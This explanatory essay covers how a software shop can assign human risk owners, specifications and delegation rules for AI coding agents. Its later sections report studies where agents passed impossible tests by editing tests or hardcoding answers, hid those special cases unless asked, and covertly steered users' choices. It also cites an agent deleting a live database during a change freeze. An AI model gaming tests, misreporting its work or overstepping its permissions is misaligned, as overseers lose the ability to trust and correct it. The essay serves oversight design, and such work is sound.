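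His case for the specification is the strongest. Every check compares the software with some statement of what it should do, but can't show whether that statement is what the shop wants. An agent can notice that the specification doesn't cover late payments, but the shop is entitled to decide whether the customer gets the goods or a refund. More capable models would not refute this claim, because it is about who is entitled to decide. This doesn't mean a person must settle every small gap. The head of product could let an agent settle the wording of help pages and still keep the authority.

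Ghanem's argument for accountability rules out the agent as the responsible party, but it doesn't establish that any individual inside the company must be responsible. He says that responsibility attaches to a "named natural or legal person", and a company is a legal person. He also grants that his argument rests on present governance arrangements, which a country could change. And he relies partly on the AI Act, whose high-risk duties don't cover the shop's coding agents.

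On halting, he points out that an attacker who has corrupted the model behind the agents has also compromised every check that runs on that model, so someone outside the system must be able to stop it. Yet he accepts that a simple automatic monitor could stop it, provided a person decides to trust the monitor and sets its thresholds. People remain responsible for that arrangement, so the case for assigning this function to them depends largely on the argument about accountability.

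Ghanem notes that none of the three functions requires a person to approve each change. How much more human involvement a change needs depends on factors such as how badly it could go wrong and how easily the shop could undo it. His framework, like Wang and Liu's, is untested and appears in a preprint. He reports no new experiment. His central claim is that agents with shared origins will fail together when they write, defend and attack software, and he labels it a hypothesis.

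### What a risk owner needs

A name in a policy file achieves little if its bearer cannot make a real decision. A risk owner needs four things.

- **Authority.** The risk owner must be able to refuse, and the refusal must take effect. If the head of security rejects the login change and a developer can merge it anyway, she has only given an opinion.
- **Information.** She needs to know what the change does, what the tests support, what nobody has tested, whom a fault would hurt and how quickly the shop could undo it. Ghanem adds the machine's own uncertainty and the limits under which it was working.
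- **Competence.** She must understand the consequences well enough to recognise a weak answer. Ghanem expects reviewers to be able to do the task unaided. A risk owner who cannot read the code needs advice from someone who can and who did not write it.
- **Time.** Suppose 40 of the shop's weekly pull requests affect orders, and the head of Orders needs 15 minutes for each (invented figures). That takes ten hours a week, and she will soon start to skim. She would do better to accept the risk of the routine changes as a class and save her attention for the others.

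### Choosing between the candidates

The engineer who instructed the agent knows best what the change was supposed to do, and personal accountability may make engineers more careful. Choudhuri and colleagues, cited by Wang and Liu, studied 448 professional developers at Microsoft and found that those who were accountable for a task were less likely to let AI act on their behalf. This association with caution isn't evidence of fewer faults. The engineer would also be judging the risk of their own request, and usually has no authority over the money or customers at stake. Naming the engineer makes sense mainly where a failure would hurt only their own team, as with a small internal tool.

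A service owner answers for a service, such as ordering, for as long as it runs. The owner is usually the best default person to accept the risk, because they have to deal with the consequences. But "service owner" can mean an engineering lead who runs the service or a business head who answers for its effect on customers. In Ross's framework, the natural authorizing official is on the business side, while the system's owner prepares the evidence. Ghanem wants the accountable person to be independent of the team that builds or operates the models, which would exclude an engineering lead whose team runs the agents.

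A business head has a different conflict of interest, since he or she often wanted the feature. Ghanem's framework doesn't remove that conflict, because the same person owns the specification and accepts the risk. Having a separate risk owner for security or payments helps offset it.

A release manager coordinates what goes out and when. This person may know the state of the servers and the sales calendar better than anyone, and is well placed to decide whether to deploy today. But one release manager who took on all 300 changes would have only eight minutes for each, even if they spent a 40-hour week on nothing else. The role is closer to that of the authorizing official's representative, who prepares and coordinates the decision to accept the risk but cannot make it.

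A committee has more knowledge than one person and may be harder for a determined colleague to pressure. But a majority can outvote the head of Payments on a question about payments, and afterwards each member can blame the others. Joint acceptance by several risk owners avoids this because each of them answers for a defined area. Federal agencies can likewise have two authorizing officials for one system if they put their agreement in writing. A committee works well as an adviser, but if it has to decide, the rules should name the member who signs.

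The shop could make the business head of each service the default risk owner, and add the heads of Payments and security when a change could cause harm in their areas. The login change would go to the head of security. The shop should choose risk owners by the harm a change could cause, not by which files it edits. For example, a colour change that adds a script to the page where customers enter their card numbers would need both the head of Payments and the head of product to accept the risk.

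### When the company is one person

In a one-person company, the founder is the engineer, the service's owner and the release manager, so nobody else can accept the risk. But the founder can judge only so many changes. Wang and Liu argue, from reasoning rather than measurement, that the rate of accepted changes cannot exceed the lowest of four limits: how far the work divides into parts that can be checked separately, and how much the founder can integrate, verify and pay for. As an invented example, if agents produced 50 changes a week and the founder could properly verify 10, at most 10 could be properly accepted. Adding agents would only lengthen the queue and increase the temptation to approve changes from summaries.

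The founder can get more independent evidence from conventional testing tools, models of different families and outside specialists. But a hired security expert is not a second risk owner, because the founder can ignore the expert's advice. If a customer's contract requires independent acceptance, the founder must either give an outsider a veto that the founder cannot override or decline the contract.

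The only person who can accept a risk may also be ill or on holiday. Wang and Liu distinguish a temporary absence from a permanent handover. The founder can arrange in advance for risky changes to wait during an absence while low-risk work continues under existing rules. A successor who takes over permanently needs the passwords, the current specification and a way to stop the agents. A larger company has the same problem when a risk owner resigns, but it can name a deputy.

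### Scapegoats and the responsibility of the organisation

Naming an individual can give a company someone convenient to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a poorly designed automated system, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even though that person had little control over what happened. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after iced-up speed sensors caused the autopilot to disconnect, leaving the crew to handle a confusing situation. The head of Orders would be in a similar position if she had "accepted" 40 changes a week based on one-line summaries.

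The philosopher Andreas Matthias describes a different difficulty, the "responsibility gap". As Ghanem summarises it, control over a learning system's behaviour passes from its designer to its training, which gradually removes the conditions for fairly holding anyone responsible for what it does. Ghanem treats the gap as a reason for the law to make somebody answerable. Such a law would settle who has to explain or pay, but it wouldn't make it fair to blame that person.

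The best reply to Elish and Matthias is to limit what the risk owner answers for. The head of security decided to release the faulty login code on the evidence she had, though she did not write it and could not have predicted what the agent would write. She controlled the decision to release if she had the authority, information, competence and time to make it properly. If she lacked any of them, the managers who gave her the role should answer for that. A record of what she knew when she accepted the risk would help to tell the two cases apart.

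The alternative to naming a person is to hold only the organisation responsible. The organisation has the money to compensate customers, and it makes the choices that often contribute to faults, such as how many reviewers to employ. This also spares individuals blame for a system they did not design. But an organisation can refuse a release only through somebody who works for it. If no one is assigned that decision, staff may each assume that a colleague has considered the risk.

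Ghanem argues that people choose more carefully when they expect to have to answer for the result. This is plausible, but he offers no measurements from software releases. He also cites a 2025 incident in which an agent deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes, and notes that the vendor's chief executive answered for it in public. But a chief executive speaks for the company, so the case fits organisational responsibility as well as it fits individual responsibility.

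The shop can hold both the company and its head of security accountable. The company compensates customers and answers to the courts, while the head of security answers inside the company for her decisions. Her written appointment should define her area of responsibility, her power to refuse, the evidence she will receive, the hours set aside for the work and her deputy. It should also promise that the company won't punish her for carefully accepting a risk that turns out badly. Whether the company would keep that promise after a serious break-in depends more on the chief executive than on the document.

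## Deciding what the software should do

The heads of Orders and Payments can judge the risk of the "expired" status only after somebody has set the purpose of the change by deciding what the status should do.

### The parts of a purpose

A purpose consists of a goal, acceptance criteria, forbidden outcomes and a priority. For the "expired" status, the goal is to let support staff distinguish customers who changed their minds from customers whose payment never came. The acceptance criteria are the goal restated as conditions anyone can check, such as that an unpaid order becomes "expired" after 30 minutes (an invented figure). Forbidden outcomes are results the shop won't tolerate even if the change meets every criterion, such as keeping a customer's money without sending the goods, or selling the same item twice. The priority determines which requirement gives way when two conflict, and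 whether this change should come before other work.

The support team's request in the issue tracker contains only the goal. If no person supplies the rest, the agent will.

### How correct code can carry out a choice nobody made

Suppose a customer orders the last coat in stock at 14:00 and pays by bank transfer. At 14:30 the order expires and the shop puts the coat back on sale. Another customer buys it at 14:31, and a minute later the bank confirms the first customer's payment.

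The program has to do something with that confirmation. If it ignores the payment, the shop keeps money for a coat it will never send. If it reopens the order, the shop has sold one coat twice. If it returns the money, the customer is disappointed but has lost nothing. Each option takes only a few lines of code and meets the 30-minute criterion.

An agent may well follow the existing code. Perhaps the program ignores payments for cancelled orders because customers who cancel rarely pay afterwards. If an agent copies this behaviour to "expired" orders, where late payments are much more likely, its code meets every written requirement but gives the shop a policy on late payments that neither head has considered. A human developer could make the same mistake, but agents write most of the shop's 300 weekly pull requests, so there are more of these small choices and fewer people who might notice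 one.

Writing down the forbidden outcomes would have ruled out ignoring the payment and selling the coat twice, but it wouldn't have settled every case. If nobody else has bought the coat by 14:32, the shop can either reopen the order or refund the customer without breaking its rules. The head of Orders may want the sale, while the head of Payments may prefer one simple rule for all late payments. They have to agree on an answer because they can't find it by reading the code.

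### Why passing tests do not settle it

When the same agent writes the code and the test, it bases both the code and the test's expected result on the same understanding of the task. An agent that assumed the shop ignores late payments will write a test to confirm that the program ignores them, and the test will pass. The test will still catch a later edit that changes this behaviour by accident, but it is not evidence that the shop wanted the behaviour. This is one reason Ghanem keeps authority over the specification with people.

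*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Moran, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests by five coding agents. Of those that changed code under test, only 49.6 percent included changes to tests. Existing tests ran 61.5 percent of the lines that agents changed in Java and 27.0 percent in Python.

Good results on individual features can also hide a failure to meet the whole specification. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small data reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not a second set that combined the same features without adding new requirements. They passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed the hidden ones. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between the two pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program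 size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Zhao and colleagues call this gap "reward hacking", meaning that the agent worked to pass the tests instead of doing the task. That fits their most blatant case, a supposed compiler that had memorised the test inputs. Other gaps may arise because the agent tried to make the features work together and failed. Either way, the shop couldn't rely on separate tests for expiry and refunds to show what happens when an order expires during a refund.

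### Many agents, one specification

One possible remedy is to have several agents build the same thing and trust what they agree on. Engineers call this N-version programming, and it works best if the versions fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than if they had failed independently.

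Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with agents, using the original specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each of 69 combinations of agent tool, model and programming language produced one version, and 48 of these passed 200 screening cases. The researchers then ran those 48 on a million random inputs and compared every answer with that of a reference program.

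At least two versions failed on each of 429 inputs. If the failures had been unrelated, this would have happened on about 115 inputs. Changing the language or the agent tool didn't remove the overlap. Most of the faulty versions went wrong on two of the specification's 15 conditions. Both required finding the smallest circle around three points, and these versions computed a different circle.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but their analysis only partly supports this. The circle problem was difficult but not ambiguous. Two other conditions were ambiguous because they didn't specify how to measure an angle, and versions that measured it differently from the reference program failed in borderline cases. That ambiguity remained after four decades of use by researchers, which suggests how hard it is for people to write a complete specification.

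Of the 48 versions the agents wrote, 27 never failed. Majority voting among three versions cut the average number of failures by about two thirds. However, a single very bad version had produced more than half of all the failures, and the other two versions in a group could outvote it. When two of the three versions made the same mistake, the majority result was wrong.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested the same idea on 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages under three styles of instruction. For each pair of solutions, the researchers compared the number of shared failures with the number they would expect by chance:

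expected shared failures = (failures of A × failures of B) / number of tests

If solution A fails 4 of 20 tests and solution B fails 5, they should share one failure on average if their failures are independent. In the study, 65.9 percent of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would predict, rising to 71.8 percent on edge cases such as the largest permitted input. Voting among five solutions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five solutions came from one model, voting achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference, so a team that gives the same model three different instructions gets little more independent evidence than it would from one solution.

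Both calculations treat all inputs as equally difficult, so some of the overlap may come from some inputs being harder than others. Ron and colleagues used only one specification, and Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest models. In the second study, the stronger models' failures also had less in common with those of the other models.

These experiments were possible because each task had a right answer that the researchers could check against. There is no right answer for how to handle the late payment until the shop decides. If 48 agents all chose to refund the customer, their agreement would show that they share a habit, not what the shop's policy is.

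### Agents that make the tests pass anyway

Sometimes the specification and the tests contradict each other. The shop might decide to reopen orders after a late payment while an old test still expects a refund. The agent should then stop and ask which is right.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often agents passed tests by violating the specification. They altered the tests for existing coding tasks so that no program could both follow the specification and pass, then told the agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. GPT-5 still passed 76 percent of one set of altered tasks drawn from real software projects, but only 2.9 percent of a comparable set of short puzzles. Where two tests contradicted each other, Claude models passed mostly by editing the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, including code that made every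 comparison come out as equal.

Newer models still do this, though not always in the same way. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave the short puzzles to three Claude 5.5 models. Sonnet passed 21.7 percent of the impossible tasks, Opus 2.8 percent and Haiku 1.7 percent. They passed by fitting the code to the wrong test, for instance by adding a special answer for one input, and none of them left an edited test behind. Ghosh's instructions and tools differed from those of Zhong and colleagues, so the figures from the two studies don't establish a trend.

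Ghosh also found that when he asked for a final report, the agents disclosed the special case in all 55 instances. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of 52. Adding one sentence telling Sonnet not to write special cases for tests reduced its forced passes from 22 to 1 on the same 60 tasks. The study is a single-author preprint, but asking for a report and adding that instruction both take almost no effort.

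Agents seem more likely to write test answers directly into their code when the task is unclear. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that three commercial agents each did this on at most 2.1 percent of 145 clear problems, but on two to four of nine ambiguous ones. Nine problems is a very small sample, and some of their tests accepted only one arbitrary choice among several valid answers, so the agents had hardly any honest way to pass.

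These experiments all put agents in situations designed to provoke misbehavior. An earlier comparison of ordinary repositories, described in *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), found that pull requests with agent involvement more often added tests, while those by people alone more often modified or deleted existing ones. The comparison mixed very different projects, and people often have good reasons to delete a test, but it suggests that agents don't routinely remove tests in normal work.

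### Who writes the specification

The shop can have a person write the specification, have an agent draft it for a person to adopt, or let an agent choose its own work within a budget.

A person who writes the specification has to think about what the shop wants before any code exists that could influence the answer. This takes time, and people overlook cases. For example, the head of product might never have thought of a payment that arrives two minutes late. Writing the specification by hand makes most sense where the forbidden outcomes matter more than the details, as with the login change. The head of security can state in a few lines that no one may enter an account without the customer's credentials, and leave the details to others.

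An agent that drafts the specification can search the code and list dozens of awkward cases in minutes, but the person may adopt the draft without making up her own mind. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites a trial in which people's AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86 percent of the time. The shop can reduce this risk by asking the agent for open questions instead of a finished text, such as "If a payment arrives after expiry, should we refund, reopen, or ask the customer?" The heads of Orders and Payments answer before they see what the agent recommends, and the agent writes up their answers. This is probably the best of the three methods for the "expired" status.

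The agent also needs permission to stop coding when it finds a gap. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's rate of forced passes on the contradictory tests fell from 54 to 9 percent. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

The head of product might give an agent a budget of 20 pull requests a week (an invented limit) and let it pick tasks from the issue tracker. The agent could then make small repairs that nobody gets round to. But a budget doesn't limit the consequences of the work. The "expired" status would use only one of the 20 pull requests but change what the shop does with customers' money. The head of product therefore also has to name the areas where the agent may choose, such as typing errors and page colours, and require it to hand over anything that changes a price, a payment or the meaning of a record.

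### Agreeing on the approach at Framer

Framer, which makes software for building websites, has a rule that separates agreeing on what a change should do from reviewing its code, as one of its engineers describes in *Cursor's Automated PR approval system at Framer*. An agent built with the coding tool Cursor sorts pull requests by risk, approves those with very low risk, and assigns a human reviewer to anything above low.

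For a low-risk pull request, the agent requires a link to a conversation in Slack, the company's chat service, where someone other than the author agreed to the approach with a written reply or an approving emoji. That person doesn't have to read the code. The agent checks that the pull request roughly matches what they discussed. If it finds no clear agreement, it withholds approval and explains why.

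The engineer presents the rule as a safeguard for cases where the agent can't tell whether anyone intended the new behaviour, because code can look good without being a change the company wants. As quoted, though, the rule covers every low-risk change. Framer's chief technology officer accepted the risk for a one-month trial, during which staff found no automatic approval that a person would have firmly rejected. In one repository, the agent approved 155 pull requests in 30 days. This account comes from the engineer who proposed the system, who doesn't say how many of the 155 needed agreement in Slack or how many later caused faults.

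Discussing the approach is quicker than reviewing code, according to the engineer, and it focuses people's effort where tests are weakest. It works only if they discuss the difficult question, which for the shop is whether to refund a late payment or reopen the order. Approving "add an expired status" would not have settled this. At Framer, any colleague can approve the approach, which may be enough for small changes. At the shop, the heads of Orders and Payments would need to agree, because they have the authority to decide what happens to late payments.

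### Setting direction and authorizing

Pistillo and colleagues make a similar distinction in their study of companies that use agents to develop new AI. They use "direction-setting" to mean deciding which research questions to investigate and which experiments to run, and "authorization" to mean approving decisions that could do severe or lasting harm if wrong, such as releasing a model. At the shop, the corresponding decisions are setting the purpose of a change and giving final approval.

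A company can require people to authorize its agents' work and still lose control of the software's direction. If agents propose all the work, a head of product who approves every release can reject what she dislikes, but she won't see the ideas that the agents left out.

Pistillo and colleagues find that decision-making is the part of AI research that companies have handed over to AI the least. People still set the broad direction and make the major release decisions. As early signs of change, they cite Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent six months earlier, and an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment.

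Both signs are weaker than they seem. "Leads" means that agents complete most of a task from a broad request while people supervise and approve the results, so a person still made the request. In the project, according to Anthropic, setting the direction was the only meaningful task left for people. Agents have taken over choosing experiments within a goal that people set. That choice is still part of direction-setting as Pistillo and colleagues define it, and it resembles an agent deciding how to handle late payments after a person has asked for an "expired" status.

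The report urges governments to require companies to disclose more, including how much computing power agents can use for experiments at their own discretion and which decisions are reserved for people. The report is about AI laboratories, but the shop could keep the same two records for any agent that works within a budget.

### Files an agent may propose to change but not change alone

The shop's decisions about purpose end up in files, and an agent that can rewrite those files can change the decisions. Agents should be free to propose edits to the following files, but a person with authority over their content must adopt each edit:

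- Specifications, including the forbidden outcomes and priorities.
- Acceptance tests, which check the acceptance criteria, and everything that determines their result. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists the ways an agent can tamper with this standard, which include changing sample data, saved reference results and expected outputs, or marking a test to be skipped.
- Approval policies, and the pipeline settings that determine which tests run.

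The repository can enforce this by letting the agent's account open a pull request for a protected file but not merge it, and by preventing any agent from approving it. These edits should go in a separate pull request so that reviewers don't miss a changed refund rule among 40 edited code files. The pipeline should also run the protected copy of the acceptance tests, even if the agent has changed its own copy.

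Agents should remain free to write and update ordinary tests. Judging by Moran's figures, most projects need more of them, and a person who had to adopt every one would soon stop reading them. The set of protected tests should be small enough that the heads of Orders and Payments know what is in it.

Protecting a test stops an agent from editing it, but the agent can still write code that treats the test's input as a special case. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests almost eliminated forced passes, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. The shop could show the agent most of the acceptance tests, keep a few hidden, and ask at the end of every task whether any code exists only to satisfy a test.

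## Deciding which releases an agent may approve

The shop's twelve reviewers still face 300 pull requests a week. Suppose the shop wants an agent to approve 180 of them (an invented figure). Its risk owners must first issue delegation rules, which are written limits on which changes an agent may approve without human review. If the pipeline deploys every merged change automatically, approving a merge also approves a release, so the rules must be strict enough for releases.

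### Standard changes

IT departments approved changes in advance long before agents could write code. ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, distinguishes normal, standard and emergency changes. The website Continuous Delivery (2010) explains that a normal change begins with a written request, which someone reviews, assesses and then authorises or rejects. A standard change is a low-risk change that the organisation has already authorised.

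*Change Management*, a guide from the US university Metro State, lists four features of a standard change: a defined event triggers it, staff have documented and proven the steps, someone has given authority in advance, and the risk is usually low. The university's later guide, *Change Enablement*, also describes a "change authority", the person or group that authorises a change. Who that is depends on the type of change and its potential impact.

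Renewing the security certificate of the shop's website would be a typical standard change, because staff follow the same steps every time. But every pull request contains new code, even if the team has made many similar colour changes before. The head of product can therefore only approve a class of changes, not a proven procedure, and something has to check whether each pull request belongs to that class. So a delegation rule needs explicit exclusions, checks on every change and a limit on volume.

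### Five criteria and five levels of autonomy

Ghanem proposes five criteria for deciding how far to automate an action:

- **Consequence** is the severity of the harm if the action is wrong.
- **Reversibility** is whether, and how quickly, someone can undo the action. Ghanem considers this the most important criterion.
- **Time pressure** is high when the decision has to come sooner than a competent person could review it.
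- **Verifiability** is high when there is a check that is independent of the agent that did the work.
- **Exposure to attackers** is high when an attacker could shape the information behind the decision, or when the action alters the models or the checks themselves.

The ratings determine the highest level of autonomy that an action may have:

| Level | Who does what | When Ghanem allows it |
|---|---|---|
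| L0, manual | A person acts; the machine at most supplies information | Always |
| L1, advisory | The machine proposes; a person decides and acts | The most allowed if verifiability is low and either consequence or exposure is high |
| L2, approved autonomy | The machine acts after a person approves that action | The most allowed if consequence is high or reversibility low, and there is time for a proper review |
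| L3, bounded autonomy | The machine acts within limits set in advance; people can halt it and audit a sample | Time pressure is high and the action is reversible or verifiable; or all but one of the L4 conditions hold |
| L4, full autonomy | The machine acts; people hear about it afterwards, if at all | Reversibility and verifiability are high, consequence and exposure are low |

Delegated approval corresponds to L3, and Ghanem calls a delegation rule an "action envelope". People always make some decisions themselves, including whether to change the specification or the envelope, accept residual risk, replace a model in any role, or disable a control.

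Ghanem leaves the thresholds for "low" and "high" to each organisation, so two organisations could rate the same change differently. His conditions also overlap, because code with severe consequences and no good independent check meets those for both L1 and L2. He doesn't say which takes precedence. The cautious reading is to use L1, the lower level. For a pull request the choice makes little practical difference, because a person decides at either level.

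Ghanem counts a high volume of pull requests as a reason to give an agent more autonomy if reviewers would otherwise approve changes without reading them. He predicts that, at high volume, auditing a sample of well-bounded actions catches more errors than asking people to approve each one, but he has not tested this. He does not count a long queue as time pressure, because a change such as a new page colour can wait.

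### The matrix of ambiguity and risk

*Designing Decision Rights for AI* (2026), from MIT CISR, a business research centre, offers a simpler scheme developed from interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. The scheme rates a decision by its ambiguity and its risk. Ambiguity is how far the data leave room for more than one reasonable answer. Risk combines the harm an error would cause with how hard it would be to reverse.

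| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Low ambiguity** | Routine: automate it, while a person watches for patterns | Consequential: automate it within guardrails; a named risk owner is responsible for improvements |
| **High ambiguity** | Exploratory: people and AI experiment together | Strategic: people lead and AI supports them |

The main example is One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company with more than fifty agents. Its leaders decided that the company must never give a customer a wrong price, and used that constraint to determine which customer interactions needed a person. They introduce agents to small groups of customers first, and no agent goes live without a named business owner. These are executives' accounts of their own practice, and MIT CISR did not test whether companies that use the matrix make fewer mistakes.

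The matrix helps identify decisions that nobody has properly made yet, because ambiguity is one of its criteria. It has no separate criterion for attackers, though, which matters for the login change. The requirement is clear (no one may enter an account without the customer's credentials) and the risk is high, so the change counts as "consequential", a category that the matrix allows a company to automate within guardrails. Ghanem would require a person to approve it, which is safer for login code because an attacker will look for a case that the guardrails don't cover.

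### Rating the shop's three changes

Ghanem doesn't discuss an online shop, so the ratings below apply his criteria to the invented example.

| | Page colour | "Expired" status | Login code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | Low | High: customers' money and goods | High: break-ins or locked-out customers |
| Reversibility | High | Low: refunds and marked orders remain | Low: a rollback can't recover stolen data |
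| Time pressure | Low | Low | Low |
| Verifiability | High: a program can measure contrast and compare screenshots | Low until the shop settles its policy on late payments, then moderate | Moderate: tests cover only the attacks that someone thought of |
| Exposure to attackers | Low | Moderate: customers choose when to pay | High |
| MIT CISR's category | Routine | Strategic, then consequential | Consequential |
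| Result | An agent may approve it (L3) | People settle the policy, and a person approves the code (L2) | A person approves it (L2) |

The colour change meets the conditions for L4, but these levels are maximums. The shop has good reason to stop at L3, because it can then audit a sample of the agent's approvals and find out whether its ratings were right. Ghanem also gives L3 to generated code in components with no security-sensitive parts.

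For the "expired" status, the decision about late payments comes first, and no agent may make it. The heads of Orders and Payments could then delegate some follow-up work, such as translating "expired" for foreign customers. They should not delegate changes to the refund code merely because the policy is clear, since an agent can still implement it wrongly and send out money that the shop won't get back.

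Ghanem limits code for authentication, authorisation and encryption to L2, whatever its size. He also wants the reviewer to judge the code before seeing the explanation from the agent that wrote it, and to use a check by a different model as a second input.

### Few changed lines, and many small approvals

A line limit, such as 20 lines, is a poor way to decide which pull requests an agent may approve, because the length of a change doesn't measure how much harm it can do. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, used 46 planted faults in three small programs, each a single local edit that the programs' basic tests missed. One fault tied the key that prevents duplicate payments to the login session instead of the customer, so a customer who logged in again and retried could pay twice.

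*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewing agent that broke a working program by deleting a small guard for an unusual case. By contrast, renaming a button style in 200 files changes hundreds of lines and may alter nothing that customers see. A delegation rule should therefore define its scope by what the code controls. Large size can be a reason to send a change to a person, because large changes are hard to check, but a change that the exclusions cover should never be exempt because it is small.

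Small approvals can also add up to a change that no one would have approved. Suppose an agent is making the order page look cleaner. On Monday it turns the "cancel order" link from blue to grey. On Wednesday it makes the link smaller, and on Friday it moves it to the bottom of the page. Each pull request changes only the appearance of an ordinary page and is easy to reverse. Together they make it hard for customers to cancel an order, which is a matter of policy and perhaps of consumer law.

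An approving agent that compares each pull request only with the previous version won't detect this. The shop can instead have the agent compare the page with the last version a person approved, and treat all pull requests from one request as a single change. The shop can also require a person to look at any page after several delegated changes.

### When another agent's check counts as independent

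The colour change received a high rating for verifiability because ordinary programs can check it. If another agent does the checking, the shop has to ask how independent that agent is. Ghanem treats independence as a property of a pair of agents, so a checker may be independent of one writing agent but share another's mistakes. Two agents can share training data, an underlying model, training methods, tools or instructions, and they can work from the same mistaken idea of what the software should do.

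The easiest of these to control is what the checker has already seen. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs written by five models and kept those whose faults were relatively hard to expose. When a model wrote tests in the same session as the faulty code, the tests detected about 14 percent of the faults. Tests written in a new session, from the task description alone, detected about 25 percent. Instructions to reason step by step didn't close the gap, and neither the number of tests nor the share of code they ran explained it. The tests written with the code in view often reached the faulty behaviour more frequently than the others did, so they probably checked for the wrong answer.

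*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct an error in their own output even though they correct the same error when someone else supplies it. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) puts the average failure rate at 64.5 percent for 14 open-source models that don't reason at length before answering, so the rate may be lower for the models that companies now use.

An approving agent has to read the code eventually. Sion and April handle this by having the checker write tests from the specification first, freeze them, and only then read the code and add more tests. Each of the 46 faults appeared in five runs, which gave 230 chances to detect one. Only the specification tests caught the fault in 27 cases, only the tests written after reading the code caught it in 7, and both caught it in 186. The full procedure detected 95 percent of the faults, compared with 85 percent for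 the writing agent's own tests. The advantage came from two of the three programs. The study measured detection of planted faults only, because the agent's original programs were all correct.

However, a new session doesn't guarantee a better review. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) gave models 30 documents and programs with 150 planted errors. Reviews in a new session scored 28.6 percent on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms, and reviews in the original session scored 27.1 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Song also could not verify all the records of the same-model reviews. The shop should still require a new session because it takes little effort, but shouldn't assume that it makes the checker independent.

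Sion and April add two conditions. The system that runs the writing agent must not be able to start, configure or stop the checker, and the checker's objective must not depend on the change being approved.

### The coincident-failure ratio

Ghanem's formula for the share of changes that carry a flaw past both agents was E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t). The coincident-failure ratio, ρ, divides this escape rate by its first term, the flaw rate times the miss rate, which is what the shop should expect if the agents fail independently:

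ρ = escape rate / (flaw rate × miss rate) = 1 + Cov(b, t) / (E[b] × E[t])

A ratio of 1 means the agents fail independently. Above 1, they tend to fail on the same changes. Below 1, the checker is better at finding this writing agent's flaws than at finding flaws in general.

There is a simpler way to read the ratio. A flaw escapes if the writing agent creates it and the checker then misses it, so the escape rate is the flaw rate multiplied by the checker's miss rate on that agent's own flaws. The flaw rate cancels out:

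ρ = miss rate on the writing agent's own flaws / miss rate on flaws from elsewhere

Suppose 5 percent of the changes the shop delegates contain a flaw, and the checker misses 20 percent of flaws from elsewhere (both figures are invented). If the agents fail independently, 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, so 1 percent of delegated changes contain a flaw that the checker misses. With a ratio of 3, the figure is 3 percent.

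| | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated changes a week | 180 | 180 |
| Changes with a flaw | 9 | 9 |
| Share of those flaws that the checker misses | 20% | 60% |
| Escaped flaws a week | 1.8 | 5.4 |

Over 50 weeks, this is the difference between 90 escaped flaws and 270. The shop could tolerate 270 misaligned headings, but not the same rate of flaws in its login code, so a good ratio can't replace the exclusions.

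A checker with a low ratio can still be bad. One that misses 80 percent of flaws, whoever made them, has a ratio of 1 but lets through 7.2 flaws a week, so the shop needs to know both the miss rate and the ratio.

### Measuring the ratio

Ghanem's method uses a probe set, a collection of changes whose flaws the shop knows. Some of the flaws come from the writing agent, and people or other tools plant the rest. The set also includes sound changes, to measure how often the checker raises false alarms. The shop runs the checker on the whole set and compares how often it misses the writing agent's flaws with how often it misses the planted ones.

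In an invented example, the checker misses 20 of 100 planted flaws and 30 of 50 flaws that the shop's own agents made. The miss rates are 20 and 60 percent, so the ratio is 3. With so few flaws, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.9 to 4.7. Ghanem recommends a separate ratio for each type of fault, because a checker may be independent on memory errors but not on access rights. Splitting the flaws by type makes each sample even smaller.

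The 50 flaws from the shop's own agents are the hardest to collect because they have to include flaws the checker missed, which the shop learns about only from human audits and later fault reports. If the shop counted only the flaws the checker caught, the measured miss rate would be zero.

A high ratio can also arise because an agent's own flaws are harder to catch. Xiang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming problems and review each other's work and their own. Counting each failing program that the reviewer didn't repair as a miss gives a rough ratio for each model. Claude left 7 of its own 10 failing programs unrepaired, but only 7 of GPT-5.5's 33, a ratio of about 3.3. GPT-5.5 also left 7 of Claude's 10 unrepaired, compared with 12 of its own 33, a ratio of about 0.5. Because both models missed the same share of Claude's failures, Claude's high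 ratio probably reflects harder problems rather than a blind spot for its own mistakes. The shop should therefore plant flaws that are about as subtle as those its agents make, or test a second checker on the same flaws.

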